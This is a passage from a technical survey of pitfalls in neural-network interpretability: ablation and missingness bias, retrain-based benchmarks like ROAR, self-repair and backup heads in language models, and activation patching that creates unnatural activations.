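Jain, Salman and colleagues (*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, 2022) measured how a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, responds when squares are blacked out in photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images in 1,000 categories. As they covered more squares, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories, including "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". The model classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. These errors are understandable, because a grid of black squares resembles a crossword.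 With a quarter of the image covered, most predictions had little to do with the original content.

This makes explanations unreliable. LIME, a popular method, switches off many combinations of image regions and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different colours for the missing regions. For ResNet-50, the regions LIME selected with different colours agreed hardly more than random selections would. The researchers then tested the explanations by blacking out the top-ranked regions. Random rankings changed the predictions about as quickly as LIME's did, so the test could not distinguish a good explanation from a useless one.

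Vision transformers offer a way around the problem. ResNet-50 slides filters across a complete grid of pixels, so any removed pixels must be replaced with something. A vision transformer processes a set of patches, each labelled with its position, so a researcher can leave some out. In the same experiments, a vision transformer kept its original prediction for many images after losing large parts of them, and its errors stayed related to the image. This benefit depends on dropping the patches from the input. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) tests explanations of vision transformers by setting all 196 patches to zero one after another, which keeps the blank patches in the input.

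### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a different solution called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) ROAR tests methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance:

1. Train a classifier and use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
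2. Replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels, for example 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat with other shares.

If the method finds the informative pixels, accuracy should fall quickly as those pixels are removed. The new classifier trains on images with missing pixels, so the test images resemble its training data. Sara Hooker and her co-authors compared each method with a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the classifier.

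ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet images correctly. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained classifier reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and most of the original classifier's failure was due to the unfamiliarity of the altered images.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. The test used the worst possible ranking, which removed the 12 uninformative inputs first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but when the model was retrained, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 were gone.

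The main experiments used three sets of photographs and 18 ranking methods, with five new classifiers trained on each altered data set. Three well-known methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to changes in each pixel, did no better than random rankings, although all three had appeared to work without retraining. Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random. Both repeatedly add noise to the image and score its pixels, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared scores.

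### Why retraining changes the question

ROAR has the same limitation as drop-and-refit importance, because it evaluates a new model. Suppose a classifier identifies birds only by their beaks, and an explanation method correctly highlights the beaks. If a classifier retrained without the beaks can identify the same birds by their wings, accuracy hardly drops, and ROAR gives the correct explanation a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR mainly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the data set, whereas removal without retraining tests the particular model.

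Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant inputs. They remove pixels in stages because, they argue, accuracy will fall sharply once the last member of a redundant group is gone, revealing the group. This works in their artificial example. In photographs, where information is spread over many overlapping features, accuracy may fall too gradually to identify any group.

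Removing pixels can also add information. If a method highlights the whole bird, blanking those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new classifier can learn to recognise species from the outline. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes this leak as a reason to avoid retraining on images altered by the method under test.

ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of the pixels from photographs of 200 bird species and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Scattered missing pixels have remaining neighbours with nearly the same colours, while a rectangle can remove the whole bird. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as a far better explanation, even though neither choice used any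 information about a classifier.

They then blurred the importance maps of existing methods. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it cannot add information about the classifier, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A similar operation that spreads each local maximum improved it in 74. Part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore come from the shape of the area they remove. Sara Hooker and her co-authors noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

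Song and colleagues prove that processing an explanation can improve its ROAR score while removing all its information about the model. In their example, the label equals the first of two random bits, and the explanation ranks either the first or the second bit higher, depending on which one the model is said to use. A processing step then ignores the explanation and always ranks the first bit higher. The ROAR score improves because the label's information is now always removed.

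ROAD, a later method, avoids retraining by filling in missing pixels with noisy estimates from the surrounding ones. *H-Sets* (2026) uses it because retraining takes a lot of computation and simple deletion creates artefacts. But blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of the 81 comparisons, so solid blocks still tend to score better even with realistic filling.

### Training a model to handle missing parts

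Another option is to include inputs with missing parts in the original training. Hase and colleagues did this for text classifiers by adding a copy of every training example with randomly chosen words removed, leaving between 5% and 50% of them. The classifiers lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average across six data sets, but on texts with missing words they were up to 22.9 points more accurate. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports no loss of performance from a similar approach on 16 data sets.

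When a model is trained with missing words from the start, the model under study can be the one people use, which is an advantage over ROAR. The developer has to plan for this, and the explanation applies to the newly trained model, not to an earlier one trained without missing words. Zheng and colleagues instead train an existing model further on randomly masked inputs. They do this once, independently of the explanation methods, which avoids the leak in ROAR. During testing, they never remove a larger share of the input than they masked in that training. The adapted model may still use its inputs differently from the original.

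Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model unchanged and correct only its output. One of their examples is a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches. Their correction takes the list of class scores z and replaces it with

Wz + b

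They choose W and b so that predictions for masked inputs match the model's predictions for intact inputs as closely as possible. With two classes, this means fitting only six numbers. The correction greatly reduced the drift towards particular classes and often did better than retraining the whole model.

This suggests that much of the drift is simple, such as a general shift towards "healthy". But the same formula applies to every image with a given share of missing patches, so it cannot correct errors that depend on which patches are missing. Some patches' importance scores can therefore still be wrong after the average drift is reduced.

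Their experiments also included XGBoost models on medical tables, which are closer to bankruptcy models. XGBoost accepts missing values directly, so an input can be removed by marking its values as missing. On two of the three tables, this caused worse drift than replacing the values with averages. If a value was rarely missing in training, the model had little chance to learn how to respond to its absence.

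### Removing words

Deleting a word may leave text unlike anything in the training data. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from texts. Classifiers remained most accurate when the researchers replaced the words with a mask token or blocked the network's attention to them. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model often left accuracy more than ten points below that of the best method.

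This last result is surprising, because plausible words should produce the most natural text. Hase and colleagues treated lower accuracy as a sign that the input was less familiar, but accuracy can also fall because the new words change the text's meaning. If a language model replaces "gorgeous" with "dull" in a film review, the sentence is still natural but now supports the opposite label. Accuracy on altered texts therefore does not clearly measure how unnatural they are.

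In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested how much the choice of replacement affects conclusions about seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other examples. They calculated how often the explanation's words preserved the prediction better than 50 random selections of the same size.

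In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty review. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so these words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the difference. Filling the gaps left by the other words with random words lowers the score to 0.61 and the share to 39%.

Deletion and replacement disagreed most for a version of Llama 3.2 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Explanations based on attention beat random selections 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, however, the same model's result was higher with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). In 5 of 28 comparisons, changing the method moved the result across the threshold that Basu and Chakraborty used for positive evidence.

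Replacing words with others drawn from different texts, without regard to the sentence, resembles an unrestricted shuffle and can create equally strange inputs. Basu and Chakraborty present replacement as more natural than deletion, but their own example produces "gorgeous a seductive an". Their comparison with random selections is more useful, because it partly controls for the damage that any removal causes. With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations did worse than random, which a raw score would not have revealed. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both methods and treating a large gap between them as uncertainty. When the two agree, as they did for a Qwen model at 77.3% and 77.5%, the conclusion is less likely to depend on how the words were removed.

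## Backup components and small ablation effects

Much of the error from blanking pixels or deleting words arises because the altered input is unusual. Compensation causes a different error, in which ablating an important component barely changes the output. With financial ratios, this happens when the shuffled ratio has a near-duplicate. In a neural network, it can happen because the ablated component has a near-duplicate, or because later components, which calculate their outputs from earlier ones, respond in a way that offsets the loss.

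### Parallel copies and self-repair

Suppose two attention heads, a and b, both carry the right answer, and the network uses whichever output is larger. Ablating head a changes nothing, because head b still supplies the same signal. The heads are parallel copies, like the predictors days outstanding and receivables/sales in a bankruptcy model.

In another network, b is normally inactive, but its output rises to compensate when a is ablated. The network's output therefore again stays the same. Researchers call this self-repair, although the network's weights don't change.

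To tell the two apart, a researcher can ablate a while freezing b, which means holding b at its output from the intact run.

| Network | Intact score | a ablated | a ablated, b frozen | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies: score = max(a, b), with a = b = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Self-repair: score = a + b, with a = 2 and b = max(0, 2 − a) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Self-repair happens within a single run of an existing model, and a table of financial ratios has no counterpart to it. The nearest equivalent is refitting, which produces a new model.

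### Backup heads in GPT-2

The first detailed case came from GPT-2-small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the network completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. On average, its raw score for the right name exceeded its raw score for the wrong one by a margin of 3.56. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output.

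Wang and colleagues then ablated all the name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%. After the ablation, other heads contributed directly to the right answer, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that sets random activations to zero and so favours networks that still work when parts are missing.

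### The Hydra effect

Compensation can occur without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays.

For each prompt, "The Hydra Effect" calculated how much every layer added directly to the raw score of the model's preferred next word. It then resample-ablated one layer and recalculated the later layers' contributions. If no later layer had responded, the score would have fallen by exactly the ablated layer's direct contribution, but it usually fell by less. In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more, so the effect was named after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

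Changes downstream restored about 70% of the lost score when the ablated attention layer was in the middle of the network. The size of the layer's direct contribution best predicted the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. The Hydra image fits this layer badly because almost all of the compensation there came from feed-forward modules that normally reduce the score of the preferred word. If a layer adds 2 to the score and a later module responds by subtracting 1, ablating the layer lowers the score by only 1, because the module no longer makes that subtraction, even though no other component has taken over the layer's job.

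### Self-repair in ordinary text

The early studies used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead resample-ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the raw score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

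Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the prediction improved.

Normalisation caused part of the effect. Before producing its final scores, a transformer divides its running total of activations by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. Suppose the right word has a raw score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and ablating the head scales up the rest by 2%. The score becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

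Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in a small model, on the words where it contributed most, zero ablation raised the normalisation scale every time, while resample ablation raised it 91% of the time.

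They also traced some compensation to individual neurons that normally lower the correct word's score. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined.

### What the 2026 studies changed

Newer measurements in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) confirm that GPT-2's heads compensate for one another. Ablating the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell to 1.72, so the backups' response had prevented about two-thirds of the loss. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the researchers held normalisation fixed, so normalisation was not the main cause of that growth.

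However, the label "backup" now looks too broad. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ablating each backup head with and without the name movers. For three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, the effect changed by at most 0.02. By this measure, these three heads add to the margin whether or not the name movers are present, and don't compensate for their absence. Other heads did respond when the name movers were removed. One head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

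Later layers also respond to earlier ones without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of language models. In five of the families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between the two outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite.

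When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes shifted its own output toward what was missing. McGrath and colleagues had asked why a network would learn to withstand damage that never occurs in use. These results suggest that some self-repair may be a by-product of adjustments the network makes in every run.

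That cannot be the whole explanation, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where researchers first saw backup heads, or in Microsoft's Phi models. They suggest that dropout in these models may be the reason, which would mean that dropout discourages this kind of adjustment.

### When patching and ablation disagree

A component can look decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that this can happen in a model with no self-repair.

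In a version of his example with three components, the score is 0.5 plus the sum of their outputs, and its sign determines the network's decision. Each component outputs 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B. The scores are therefore 3.5 for A and −1 for B, and both decisions are correct. The table shows the results for B.

| Intervention on B | Component outputs | Score | Does the decision flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
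| None | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −1.0 | |
| Patch one component from A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ablate one component | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | No |
| Ablate two components | 0, 0, −0.5 | 0 | Tie |
| Ablate all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

Patching a component raises the score by the difference between its outputs on the two inputs, 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. Ablating it raises the score by only 0.5, because its output on B goes from −0.5 to zero. The score has to rise by more than 1 to flip the decision, so patching any one component flips it but ablating any one does not.

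Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, but the components in this example are not duplicates. Their effects add up, and each ablation moves the score by the same 0.5. A researcher who recorded the score instead of the decision would see that all three matter. The disagreement also depends on the replacement value, since an ablation that used the output on A instead of zero would be identical to the patch.

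The same disagreement occurs in GPT-2, even when the replacement activations come from the same pair of sentences. Vaidyanathan and colleagues copied one name mover's activation from a normal sentence into the run on a sentence with three unrelated names. This raised the margin by 2.58, more than copying any other head's activation did. The reverse replacement lowered the margin in the normal run by only 0.29, which ranked the head twelfth.

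Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Replacing them in the normal run noticeably hurt performance, but copying them into the other run had almost no effect, because their signal is useful only when combined with the signals of other heads. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would miss one of the two groups of heads.

### Ablating components together

Joint ablation can reveal compensation by removing a component and its substitutes in the same run. For two components,

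joint effect = effect of a + effect of b + interaction

For the parallel copies in the first table, ablating either copy alone has no effect, while ablating both has an effect of 2 (2 = 0 + 0 + 2). The whole effect therefore comes from the interaction, which single ablations cannot measure. Gong and colleagues found that ablating GPT-2's name movers together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

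*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a ratio of 14 for a group of early components in transformers that reverse or sort sequences, and calls the components' impact negligible. That may be true of each component alone. The ratio is a reason to doubt that it is true of the group, though 14 times a very small effect can still be small.

Interactions can also be negative, so a larger ablation does not always do more damage. In the experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, ablating the 26 heads of the GPT-2 circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped when the circuit was intact, but pushed the output towards the wrong name once the circuit was ablated.

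The main difficulty is the number of possible groups. A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty one, so the 26 heads have about 67 million and all 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing only pairs would take 10,296 joint ablations for the 144 heads, but it would miss three exact copies, because one copy would remain in every test.

Researchers therefore test only some of the groups. To check whether their 26 heads formed a complete explanation, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network and compared the two margins. The margins differed only slightly when they removed random groups or groups with a shared function. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, showed that the circuit was incomplete. It found groups that the easier searches had missed, with differences of up to 3.09,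 or 87% of the original margin.

A greedy search that selects components by the damage their removal causes can miss exact copies. If three components are identical, removing the first one changes nothing, so the search has no basis for selecting it.

Gong and colleagues start from a group that the researcher already considers important. They measure the effect of ablating each component outside the group, once with the group present and once with it removed, and rank the components by how much the effect grows. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, this takes 284 evaluations, including the two baselines. They also prove that, in the intact network, a completely dormant backup can match a useless component in its activation, in the slope of the output with respect to that activation, and in the effect of ablating it alone. In that case, a score built only from these three measurements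 cannot distinguish the two.

Their ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best standard attribution method they applied to the intact network. The AUROC fell to 0.40 when they computed the ranking after removing other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the ranking depended on removing the right group. A search for heads that tend to be active together reached 0.93 without removing any heads, but ablating the heads it chose reproduced the effect of ablating the known backups less closely. The test also somewhat favours the new ranking, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their contributions after a similar ablation.

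The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across 12 further tests in GPT-2, the rank correlation between the scores and the measured repair averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the selected heads filled gaps in a circuit better than random heads, but they beat a stronger comparison group in only five of the eight. The method also needs a starting group, which is hard to find if every member has a substitute.

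### What a near-zero effect means

If ablating a head barely changes the output, a researcher can say that the network does not need that head for the tested behaviour, given these inputs, this replacement for the head's output and all the other components intact. An engineer who wants to delete only that head needs to know little more.

A head whose ablation has little average effect may still carry relevant information or contribute in a normal run. It may even be necessary for some inputs. If ablation raises the score by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is zero, so researchers should also report the spread across inputs.

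Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is a smaller problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects, because a few components matter far more than the rest and usually still stand out when compensation hides part of their effect. The argument is reasonable when repair is partial, as it usually was in their data, but it fails when repair is complete and helps little with borderline components.

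Further tests can narrow down the explanation for a near-zero effect.

| Further test | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the component and freeze the later ones | The output now changes | Later components were compensating |
| Ablate it together with possible substitutes | The damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects | The components can stand in for one another |
| Copy its activation into a corrupted run | The behaviour returns | The component can supply the missing signal |
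| All three | Little change | The component probably has little to do with the behaviour on these inputs |

Even the last row depends on testing the right substitutes. If an engineer finds 50 heads that are harmless to remove one at a time, the engineer still has to test the network with all 50 removed, because some may be harmless only when the others are present.

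## Activations that the network never produces by itself

Compensation can make an important component look dispensable. Activation patching can also give a false positive, in which the altered network produces the expected answer by a route it never uses on ordinary inputs. If an intervention creates activations outside the natural distribution and later layers respond to them, the network can extrapolate, as a forest does on firms with shuffled predictor values.

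### Swapping one number at a time

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that some swaps must create such activations. In their simplest case, a network represents each input by two numbers, and the points for one class fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one input might lie at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), both on the edge. If a researcher copies the r from (r, 0) into the first position of (0, r), the result is (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

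√(r² + r²) = √2 × r, or about 1.41r

Each number is within its usual range, but the point is well outside the disc.

Shuffling can likewise give a firm a combination of ratios that no real firm has, such as an equity ratio of 0.55 and a liabilities ratio of 0.95. Real firms lie on a line where the two ratios sum to 1, and almost every swap leaves that line. This is more extreme than when points cover a disc evenly, where only about 9.5% of random swaps land outside the disc.

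Grant and colleagues extend the proof to any number of dimensions. A set contains the result of every swap only if it includes all combinations of the values that its coordinates take. If such a set is also convex, meaning it has no holes or dents, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. With a ball, an ellipse or a tilted box, some swaps produce points outside the set. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens or whether the output changes.

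They also measured what three common methods do to the activations of Llama-based language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two kinds of input to an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with an approximate reconstruction made from a few learned features.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a combination of activations to swap, by training until the swap produces the intended answer.

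Grant and colleagues calculated the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations for each of the three methods. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must be moved to match the other. All three distances were larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not invalidate the methods, since the difference may not affect later layers.

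### Harmless and harmful departures

Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two activations. Adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other may create a pair that never occurs naturally, but the layer's output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call such departures from natural activations harmless for most claims about what the network computes. They could still mislead someone who wants to know what one of the two activations does by itself.

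A departure is harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms, if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, the network calculates three units from four activations, a to d:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

It assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units' activations is positive. The average difference between the natural activations of the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows of the table show the result of adding this difference to each class B activation.

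| Activations (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both inputs switch to class A, as the researcher intended. But (0, 0, 1, 0) switches only because of unit 3, which is zero for every natural input.

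Grant and colleagues then move this patched point to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations. The total falls to zero, which they take to confirm that the unnatural activation caused the switch. This is weak evidence, because the nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two class A activations. The network doesn't assign that average to class A either, so a point between natural activations may also be unnatural. The activity of unit 3 is better evidence for their conclusion.

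A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number representing the context. The patched input switches to class C when this number exceeds 0.75, while the threshold for the natural inputs is at least 1.25. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts below 0.75 would see nothing wrong.

### Patching along a direction

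Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch along a single direction can succeed in the same misleading way. Their smallest example is a network that outputs its own input. For an input x, the three hidden activations h₁, h₂ and h₃ are x, 0 and x, and

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃. Although h₁ varies with the input, it does not affect the output. Changing h₂ would affect the output, but h₂ is always 0.

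To patch along a direction v, a vector of length 1, the researcher calculates how far each activation extends along v. If these lengths are p for the source and q for the target, then

patched activation = target activation + (p − q)v

The table shows what happens when the source input is 5 and the target input is 1.

| Patch | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
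| Along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Along h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Along h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Along an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Patching the mixture changes the output, although patching either of its parts alone does not. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs makes the patch large, and the patch pushes h₂ away from 0, which changes the output. Someone who saw only the output could conclude that the mixture carries the signal.

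Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2-small, on the task of completing sentences with the right name. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in which name came first. With DAS, they looked for a direction that carries the order of the names, first in a feed-forward module that seemed to contribute little to the task, and then in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the margin between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the patched network scores the wrong name higher on average, as intended.

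| What they patched | Feed-forward module | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that later computation does not use. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues considered only the three name movers when deciding which part was disconnected. All three patches give consistent results there, so the direction probably carries the order of the names. In the feed-forward module, most of the direction's effect depends on the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly increases the margin.

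They expect such directions to be common. The module has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its outputs. They even found an effective direction after replacing the module's weights with random numbers, so that direction cannot reflect anything the module had learned.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAS, accept the mathematics but reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that natural activations usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction with a disconnected part can still describe the network faithfully.

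The main example is h₃ in the small network. When Wu and colleagues remove its disconnected part, the patch changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so it keeps only 20% of its effect. By this test, h₃ would be an illusion too, even though both sides agree that it carries the signal.

The 20% figure depends on whether the remaining part of the direction, which is shorter than 1, is rescaled. Wu and colleagues patched with it without rescaling. They say that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would strengthen their objection, but the patch then gives the full output of 5 and h₃ passes. The misleading mixture of h₁ and h₂ also passes after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, which has a single output and so only one direction that affects it.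 The test is more informative for GPT-2, where it gave very different results for the module and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 effect too weak to matter, because the patch changed the network's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They point out that halving the margin can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In this experiment, however, GPT-2 initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the margin brings that to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

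In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make a larger GPT-2 model give the wrong location for a landmark, training each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues have a stronger criticism of this experiment, which is that such a direction may only produce one memorised answer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote their reply, later joined the original team. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small data set.

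The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a part of the network. The feed-forward module could contain two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel each other out, in which case the patch would be changing a real signal. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but find it implausible, because nearly every module between two communicating components would need such a pair. Either way, the −8% for the whole activation is good evidence that the module does not normally supply this signal.

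### Planting hidden pathways

In a real network, nobody knows which successful patches used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to the language models GPT-2-small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

A planted unit calculates a weighted sum of the activations in a later layer and outputs

max(0, sum − threshold)

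Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly above the largest sum on any of their test prompts, so the unit outputs zero on all of those prompts and does not change the model's behaviour. If an intervention pushes the sum past the threshold, the unit becomes active and can change the answer. Each altered model had 24 such units.

The planted pathways were of four kinds. "Silent" pathways use new units that write directly to the output. "Hijack" pathways drive one existing neuron, and "distributed" pathways drive 64. "In-range" pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual. An in-range pathway is like a shuffled firm whose ratios are all ordinary but cannot occur together.

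The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she". For every intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted pathways off and checked the answer again. If the intervention produced the intended answer only when the pathways were on, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, which varied the model, task, layer and kind of pathway.

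### Why distance is a poor warning sign

Liu and Chen first tested whether wrong-mechanism successes tend to lie further from natural activations than genuine successes do, which would give an AUROC above 0.5. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer. A second measure, the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations, did no better. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small shift change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

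Reversing the score would not fix the problem. On the verb task, both distances were near chance in the Pythia models, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.62. The AUROCs were higher, from 0.53 to 0.84, when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and looked for any interventions that depended mainly on a planted pathway. But researchers most need a warning when an intervention has succeeded, because that is when they draw a conclusion from it.

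Some researchers already use distance as a safeguard. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score AI outputs, describes a check based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average relative to the natural spread. The software flags patches with distances above 2, then labels them harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. It can therefore label a genuine patch pernicious because its effect is large, and it doesn't flag a patch that succeeds through the wrong mechanism if the activation is close to natural ones. In Liu and Chen's tests, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82.

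The threshold of 2 is also too low for activations with many dimensions. If an activation consists of 768 normally distributed numbers, its squared Mahalanobis distance averages 768, so a typical natural activation has a distance of about 28. Unless the software rescales the distance, it will flag almost every activation.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers evidence that some interventions keep activations close to natural ones. In Google's Gemma 3, the altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, similar to the natural variation between prompts. But Liu and Chen's results show that closeness alone cannot rule out a wrong mechanism. Stronger evidence from the Gemma 3 experiments is that the interventions moved activations about equally far at several token positions but changed the model's stated confidence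 at only one. General disruption would probably have had an effect at the other positions too.

### Clamping the later layers

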